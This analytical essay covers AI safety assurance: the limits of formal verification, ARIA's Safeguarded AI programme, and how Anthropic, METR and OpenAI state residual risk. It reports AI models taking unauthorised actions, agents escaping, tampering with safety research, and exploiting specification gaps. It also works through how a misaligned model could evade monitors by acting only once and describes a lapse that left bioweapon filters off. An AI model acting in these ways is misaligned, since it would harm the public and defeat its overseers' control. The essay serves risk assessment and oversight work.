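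In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that proofs of this kind will soon protect anyone from the most serious AI threats. He argues that a proof applies to symbols and can't guarantee what happens to physical things. He mainly criticizes *Provably safe systems* (2023), in which Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made stronger claims for mathematical proof.

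He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults. They had no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't crash the computer. About half of all missions to Mars have failed. In one analysis, software accounted for roughly a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would have left most of it in place.

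A proof about computer memory can be correct and still mislead. A circuit diagram may imply that no program can alter a protected memory cell. But a rowhammer attack can disturb the cell electrically by rapidly changing the cells on either side, as If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* explains. Dalrymple and colleagues know that attackers have broken verified systems through the hardware, and they describe a plan to build up from simple physical components whose behaviour engineers can also prove. This would remove some gaps, but the proofs would still depend on people's current understanding of physics and on the factory having made the parts correctly.

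A proof about software may rest on an unproven assumption. In 1979 the computer scientist Michael Rabin showed that anyone who could break his encryption system could also factor a very large number. People called the system "provably secure", although the proof assumed that factoring such numbers is too hard in practice. Luke Muehlhauser used this example in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). Rabin's proof was still useful because it reduced a vague worry about the whole system to a precise mathematical question.

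Dickson's other main objection is that the most worrying threats are too complicated to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, he argues, researchers would have to simulate its effects on the human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

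A reader of Dickson's post replied that he had attacked a more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. They suggest, for instance, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Its makers would only have to prove that the machine compares every order with a list and refuses any match, which doesn't require simulating a body. The guarantee would also be much narrower, because it wouldn't cover a new pathogen that isn't on the list.

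The reply is fair but limited. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a system that would verify whether any given sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit, and Dickson's objection applies to that system. They also propose systems to diagnose disease and stabilise the climate, which would need equally ambitious models. But Dickson overstates the plan when he treats it as a promise of zero failures, since it also allows for proven limits on the probability of harm.

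Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general objection that the world is too complex and gave three replies:

- A world model can include uncertainty. In the warehouse, the model didn't have to predict where people would walk, only how fast they could move.
- Any AI able to carry out a complicated plan against humanity would need to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible.
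- Every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them visible.

The reply about uncertainty is the strongest, but if the model allows for people running at any speed, the robot may never be able to move. The reply about powerful AI is weaker, because a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan when an AI needs only one that works. The last reply is right, and it is a good reason to write down the assumptions even when nobody can complete the proof.

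A customer could check every line of a proof and still not know whether it describes the machine they are using. Dickson thinks this is even harder to know with an online chatbot, because a user can't see which model is answering. Inspectors would need continuous access to the company's hardware and code.

### How ARIA changed its plans

Dalrymple set out to try the approach at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its £59 million programme, *Safeguarded AI*, began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies each output before it takes effect.

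The programme no longer expects that agreement to come in time. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, wrote in her revised programme thesis (2026), published in May, that timely international consensus had become less likely. ARIA had earlier cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity, partly because it had wrongly expected that developers might keep the most dangerous AI from the public.

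Another reason was that AI was improving faster than expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had dropped plans to fund a team to train specialised AI for the programme because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. In August 2026 it placed the programme's research area, *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), within a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere, without affecting active funding.

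The programme is still ambitious, but it now focuses less on guaranteeing what an AI does in the world and more on guaranteeing what an AI makes, especially software. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control. If AI agents attacked those systems, the firewall would reduce the damage they could do, but it would not make the underlying model any safer.

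### What better theorem-proving changes

AI systems became much better at finding proofs during 2026, and solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. This removes much of one old obstacle to relying on proofs of software. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini worried that such proofs might contain errors, and thought no practical problem was yet small and well understood enough for a proof to give nearly complete assurance. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* argues more broadly that human proofs are unreliable, which limits how confident anyone can be in their conclusions.

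Computer-checked proofs are much more reliable than tests. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it, so people don't have to trust the AI that found it. Dalrymple also expects proofs to be harder for AI to fake than test results. A program can cheat on a test by getting only the tested cases right, but a proof has to cover every case.

A proof covers every case of the written requirement, but that requirement may not match what its author wanted. For example, a company might ask an AI to write a program that sorts a list of numbers, along with a proof that the result is always in increasing order. A program that deletes the whole list meets this requirement, since an empty list is never out of order. The proof would be correct even though the program is useless, because the company forgot to require that the sorted list contain the same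 numbers as the original.

An experienced programmer would notice that mistake in seconds. Gaps in a specification for an agent that runs a business are much harder to notice, and an AI under pressure to produce a proof has a reason to exploit them. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. She wants tools that help them by finding unusual cases and hidden assumptions. She also sees an unsolved problem in showing that a proof applies to the system actually in use, which was one of Dickson's objections.

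Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help more with proving than with modelling, and its progress in mathematics is consistent with that. Mathematicians had stated their famous problems precisely long before anyone solved them. Nobody has yet stated "this agent will not harm people" as precisely, and even a better theorem-prover would need such a statement before it could attempt a proof.

### Designing a system so that people can check it

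Whether people can verify a system depends partly on early design choices. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can manage a formal proof or an accurate reliability analysis only if they design the system with that in mind. Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping the functions that matter most for safety in small, separate parts, and designing systems so that nobody has to rely on nearly perfect software. Under British guidance for nuclear plants at the time, engineers could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however good it seemed, so a plant that needed better odds also had to have a separate safety mechanism.

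An AI developer can't prove that a frontier model will respect a restriction, but it could similarly put the permission checks, the activity log and the off switch outside the model. These parts could be simple enough to test thoroughly, and sometimes to prove correct. Dalrymple and colleagues list several such projects, including chips that work only in certain places or can be shut down remotely. Proving the software correct could close some of the gaps that agents have used to escape. Since OpenAI's agents first made contact during a training run, these controls need to be in place before training begins.

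## How developers state the risk that remains

Some risk remains after testing and safeguards, and a developer has to tell customers, regulators and the public about it. It can do this in four ways, which commit it to very different things: a guarantee, a number with the basis for it, a rating such as "low" with an argument for it, or an admission that it can't justify any number.

| Statement | What the speaker has to defend | What would show it wrong | Usual misreading |
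|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee: "this robot can't hit anyone who moves at 2 metres a second or less" | The proof and each of its assumptions | One collision while the assumptions hold | People forget the assumptions |
| Number with its basis: "at most 3 failures in 10,000 requests, judging by 10,000 clean tests" | The method, and the claim that the tests resemble real use | A clearly higher failure rate in use | People treat the figure as a fixed property of the machine |
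| Rating with an argument: "the risk is low, for these reasons" | Every step of the argument, and the meaning of "low" | A false step, or odds outside the range that "low" covers, if the speaker has given one | Readers supply their own meaning of "low" |
| Admission: "nobody can justify a number" | The claim that the available evidence supports no figure | Somebody producing a well-founded figure | Some people hear "tiny" and others hear "enormous" |

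Words such as "low" can mislead even the people who choose them. In 1951 the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent helped write an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change deals with this by publishing a scale on which "very unlikely" means a chance of 0 to 10%. Most people would want the chance of a catastrophe to be below 10% before calling it very unlikely.

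Some numbers also have better support than others. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR used benchmark scores to estimate in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This is much weaker evidence because it rests on their impressions.

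### The Shuttle and the reactor study

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of Challenger in January 1986, found that working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

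The managers' figure did not come from experience, since 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 4%. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and then, in 2003, Columbia. The chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and about 39% if the engineers' had been. NASA later calculated that the risk on the earliest flights had been around 1 in 10, so even the engineers may have underestimated it.

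The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, based its numbers on far more analysis. His team traced how pumps, valves and operators could fail in sequence, then combined the probabilities to estimate the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study's summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

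In 1978 a review panel concluded that it could not tell whether the Reactor Safety Study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their margins of error. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study's estimates had implied one core melt in nearly 300 years for the roughly 70 American reactors then operating.

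One accident can't refute such an estimate, but the panel had been right to distrust the stated margins of error. The study's account of how a reactor might fail proved more useful than its overall figure. It had identified small leaks and operator errors as major dangers, and both played a part at Three Mile Island. Regulators returned to its methods after the accident and still use them.

### Anthropic's rating and what it measures

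Anthropic mostly states the remaining risk as a rating. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of misaligned AI actions contributing to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's *Risk Report* of February 2026, the first that its Responsible Scaling Policy required, used almost the same words. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk for Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

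The next increase came in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of 14 August, which covers events up to 15 July. Its first threat model is "misalignment in high-stakes settings", in which an AI with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes later disasters more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

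In February, Anthropic had given priority to cases that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half, for example from a hypothetical 4% to at least 6%. Some readers nevertheless thought the change concerned a lesser danger. SiliconANGLE called the category "Threat Model 2" and said it covered smaller hazards than biological weapons.

Words such as "low" and "very low" convey little by themselves, as an incident in June shows. The summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 gave the alignment risk as "low", while a later section gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June, but seven weeks later its official rating was "low".

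Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misalignment after safeguards are in place. This combines probability with severity, as engineers do, so very different dangers can receive the same rating. For example, a 1-in-100 chance of 10,000 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of 100 million deaths both come to 100 expected deaths.

The February report included "innocent mistakes" by a model in high-stakes situations as part of the threat, but the August report leaves them out, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The rating rose even though the category became narrower in this respect. Mowshowitz thinks the omission matters because much of the damage in the Hugging Face affair was incidental to what the agents were trying to do.

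### The chain of claims

To reach its rating, Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would affect a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular contexts. The expected harm from each kind is the chance that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

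| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about the danger | Anthropic's claim about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent catastrophic harm |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm |
| Unknown, severe and limited to some contexts | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely to prevent catastrophic harm |

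Anthropic supports the table with three more claims. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving noticeable signs. It also argues that examining eight possible paths to catastrophe was enough. Finally, it judges the risk that someone has deliberately engineered a model to be misaligned to be low.

The claim that the model lacks strong covert capabilities matters most, because much of the other evidence is that nobody has seen the model behave badly. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is pervasively misaligned without anyone knowing, and safeguards would stop half the resulting catastrophes. The remaining risk is 0.5%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the model does have strong covert capabilities, and that if it does, hidden misalignment is ten times as likely and safeguards stop only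 a tenth of the catastrophes. The risk in that case is 9%, which brings the total to 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 9% = 1.35%. Two-thirds of that total comes from the possibility that the claim is false. These figures are invented, but Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

Anthropic also expects a misaligned model to attempt harm many times, so monitors should catch at least one attempt before the harm becomes catastrophic. If monitors see half of a model's work and recognise one in ten of the attempts they see, each attempt has a 5% chance of discovery, and the chance of catching at least one of 60 attempts is 95%. But a model that acted only once, when it could do the most damage, would have a 95% chance of escaping notice. Anthropic argues separately that it would probably catch and contain irreversible threats, such as a model copying itself to outside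 computers. Mowshowitz was not convinced that the company could reliably stop this in future.

He also objected that misalignment limited to some contexts may be no less dangerous than the pervasive kind, because a model might misbehave only when it is sure it isn't being tested. If pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed, he doubts that safeguards would catch its effects. He also argued that Anthropic designed its defences with the eight listed pathways in mind, so showing that those eight are unlikely is little evidence that a ninth is unlikely too.

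According to Mowshowitz, the claims alone would have supported "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. He thought this uncertainty was enough to justify the higher rating, even for someone who accepted every claim. Anthropic was in effect allowing for the chance that its own argument was wrong, as Ord and colleagues recommend, though without a calculation.

### The listed limitations

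The report names four main limitations:

- Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.
- Relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.
- Models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

These four doubts are connected. If models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, its evidence about covert capabilities is weaker, and so is its evidence about how models behave in particular contexts. The possibility of sudden change limits how long the rating stays useful, because the rating covers present models and Anthropic is already training others.

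The evidence was also incomplete. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts from that test when it published its own report ten days later.

Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review the report, with access to internal documents. According to iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news article, the model called the report mostly candid but objected that one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed and that the report left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. Outsiders can learn something from such a review, but it isn't independent evidence that the model has no hidden abilities, because a model with hidden abilities could write a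 similar one.

### Eleven months without filters

The report also disclosed a safeguard failure in a different category, chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's classifiers are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone make such weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people took part in 133 million exchanges during that time.

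iXBT reports that the cause was a software setting meant only for Anthropic's own staff. The setting switched off blocking and logging, so none of this traffic reached the company's monitoring systems. After discovering the problem, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search all the conversations. The search flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from the company's own teams. Staff read 62 closely and found no clear case of malicious use.

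That result is reassuring, but how much depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 would have missed. It also doesn't show what the safeguard would have done if someone had tried to misuse the platforms.

Anthropic inferred that it was now more likely to have other problems it didn't know about, and I think that inference is right. For eleven months the company received no alarms from these platforms because nothing was recording them, and it could have wrongly concluded that they were safe. The same doubt applies to any other safeguard that it judges mainly by a lack of alarms.

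The failure also undermines Anthropic's February rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The classifiers were still off at the time, and Anthropic did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on its security findings, says the company has since raised this rating too, though no higher than "low". The February rating may have been right about the harm that would follow, but it relied on a safeguard that was partly missing.

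### What METR could check

On 20 October METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside assessment of the misalignment chapter. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to do it before the company announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's.

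Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions. Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* is that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

A review like this can find gaps in an argument, but it can't easily find false statements of fact. Someone with only the February report could not have discovered that classifiers were off on the contractor platforms. METR's agreement is therefore worth less than a second assessment based on separate evidence would be.

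METR's reviews of the chapters on automated research follow a similar pattern. In May METR found that the February report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". From the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating of "very low", but it accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

METR had extensive private data for the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic said they had not. METR's measured range of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so it doesn't show whether the threshold was crossed. According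 to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it had been, and Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions.

METR has accepted Anthropic's ratings several times while criticising the arguments for them. The ratings may be right even though the arguments need work. But a rating as broad as "low" is also compatible with a wide range of evidence, so METR and Anthropic could agree on the rating and still disagree considerably about the odds.

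### How OpenAI states it

In its system cards, OpenAI mainly classifies what a model can do and says less about how much risk remains. In the August 2025 card for GPT-5, for example, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, its threshold for "High" capability. It treated the model as "High" anyway, as a precaution, and switched on the safeguards for that level.

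Here OpenAI admits what it doesn't know and still makes a decision. The decision commits it to particular safeguards, which outsiders can test by attacking them, but not to any view of how likely a disaster is once those safeguards are running. Anthropic tries to judge that likelihood in its report, which is harder to do and makes the report more informative but also harder to check. Readers may also mistake OpenAI's "High" label for a measure of danger, when it describes capability. A highly capable model with good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one with none.

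### Numbers that express an opinion

Paul Christiano said in his November 2026 lectures that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He added that any figure is a subjective opinion, because nobody has a quantitative model or a reference class of similar events from which to estimate the probability. His own estimate was "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real figure will be much lower because developers will be more careful, but he still considers the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies.

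These statements are consistent. He admits that the evidence does not determine a number, but he gives one to show what he believes. "High risk" alone might mean 2% to one listener and 80% to another. By giving a figure, he commits himself to acting, and advising others to act, as though a takeover were a serious prospect.

It is very hard to show that Christiano is wrong, however. Suppose one forecaster gives a takeover a 50% chance and another gives it 1%. If no takeover happens, the evidence favours the second forecaster by a factor of only about two, because the second gave that outcome a 99% chance and the first gave it 50%. Christiano's figure also applies only to the fastest path, so if companies slow down and no takeover happens, his forecast will not have been tested.

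In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against using such numbers in policy. They consider three ways of estimating the risk. Forecasters can't extrapolate from past cases because none are similar enough. They can't calculate the risk from a theory, as astronomers can for an asteroid impact, because no adequate theory exists. So they have to rely on personal judgement. In one large forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with excellent records gave 0.38%, and the two groups still disagreed after long discussion.

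A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show who is right, either. Forecasters who give rare disasters a 1% chance and those who give them 0.01% will both look accurate as long as none occurs. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly criticizes seemingly precise claims, and calls for examining the particular routes to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind the mathematics.

This is a strong objection to putting anyone's figure into a cost-benefit calculation. Doubling the yearly risk reversed the best policy in Charles Jones's example, and the estimates of the two groups in the tournament differed by much more than a factor of two. But a government that rejects the numbers still has to decide what to do. If it lets development continue, it is acting as though the risk were tolerable. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves prefer resilience partly because they judge a sudden loss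 of control to be unlikely.

Company leaders often describe the remaining risk in words that fit almost any odds. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that nobody can eliminate the risks of AI, but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". The first part rules out a guarantee, which hardly anybody expected. No disaster could refute the second part, because Amodei could always say that somebody had made the wrong choices. It is also compatible with his earlier estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe, if he expects some of those choices to be bad.

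Mowshowitz replied that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it, and asked for a much better safety case. He agreed that carelessness can make the risk worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Amodei still has to show that care will be enough for far more capable systems.

### Who has to prove what

On the evening before Challenger's last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching. They feared that cold weather would stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working, but they had little data. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had been asked to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. With so little data, neither side could prove its case, so the decision depended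 on who had the burden of proof.

The same is true of AI when nobody knows the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, because a government that limits what people may do owes them reasons they can reasonably accept. This is a good rule for a new chatbot that might give bad recipes, because a needless restriction would deprive the public of a useful product, while the developer can withdraw the chatbot if it turns out to be harmful.

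There are better reasons to put the burden on the developer when a failure would be irreversible. The developer has most of the evidence, and outsiders can't test a model such as Anthropic's Model 2 unless the company lets them. The developer also chooses to create the risk and keeps much of the profit, while everyone else shares the danger.

The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Let *p* be the chance that a system is catastrophically unsafe, *L* the loss from building it if it is unsafe, and *D* the loss from holding back if it would have been safe. Building is the better choice only when *p* × *L* is less than (1 − *p*) × *D*, so *p* must be below *D*/(*D* + *L*). If the catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as the delay, *p* must be below about 1 in 1,000, and a developer that can show only that disaster is unlikely has not met that standard.

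Bostrom would answer that delay also causes deaths, so *D* is large and the standard should be looser. This is a disagreement about values, and no test of a model will resolve it. It changes how strong the developer's evidence must be, but doesn't shift the burden of proof to the critics.

Putting the burden of proof on developers means that a regulator will sometimes block a system that would have been safe. If the regulator never says what evidence would be enough, the requirement amounts to a ban. The regulator therefore has to name the decision at issue, such as starting a training run or releasing a model, and say in advance what the developer must show for it.

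### Rewriting an assurance

Suppose a company announces, "Our new model is our safest yet, and the remaining risk is low." According to Anthropic, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the first half of such a sentence usually means that the new model did better than the old one in tests that somebody designed. The second half leaves out what might happen, over what period, and what counts as low.

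An accountable version, with invented figures, might read:

> From January to June, our staff will use this model for software work in about 600,000 sessions. We are assessing the risk that the model gains control of a server we have not assigned to it. Our monitors found no attempt to do this in 20,000 trial sessions. When outside reviewers planted 100 realistic attempts, the monitors caught 90. If the coming sessions resemble the trial, we can be 95% confident that the model will make an attempt in fewer than 1 in 6,000 sessions, which still allows up to 100 attempts. We rely on the sandbox to stop those attempts. We rate the chance that one succeeds as low, meaning below 1 in 100 over the six months. This is our judgement, not a measurement, and the outside reviewers put the chance at 1 in 30. We do not know how the model would behave if it were confident that nobody could detect it, and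 we have no test for this. The board's risk committee has accepted the risk. We will suspend use and publish the reason if an attempt succeeds or if the monitors catch fewer than 80 of the next 100 planted attempts.

The 1 in 6,000 comes from the rule of three, adjusted for the attempts the monitors miss: 3 ÷ (20,000 × 0.9). A critic could object that 1 in 100 is too high, that the trial sessions were too short, or that the committee should have believed the reviewers. If the monitors caught only 60 planted attempts in March, the company would have to suspend the model and explain why, but it could still repeat its original sentence after that result.
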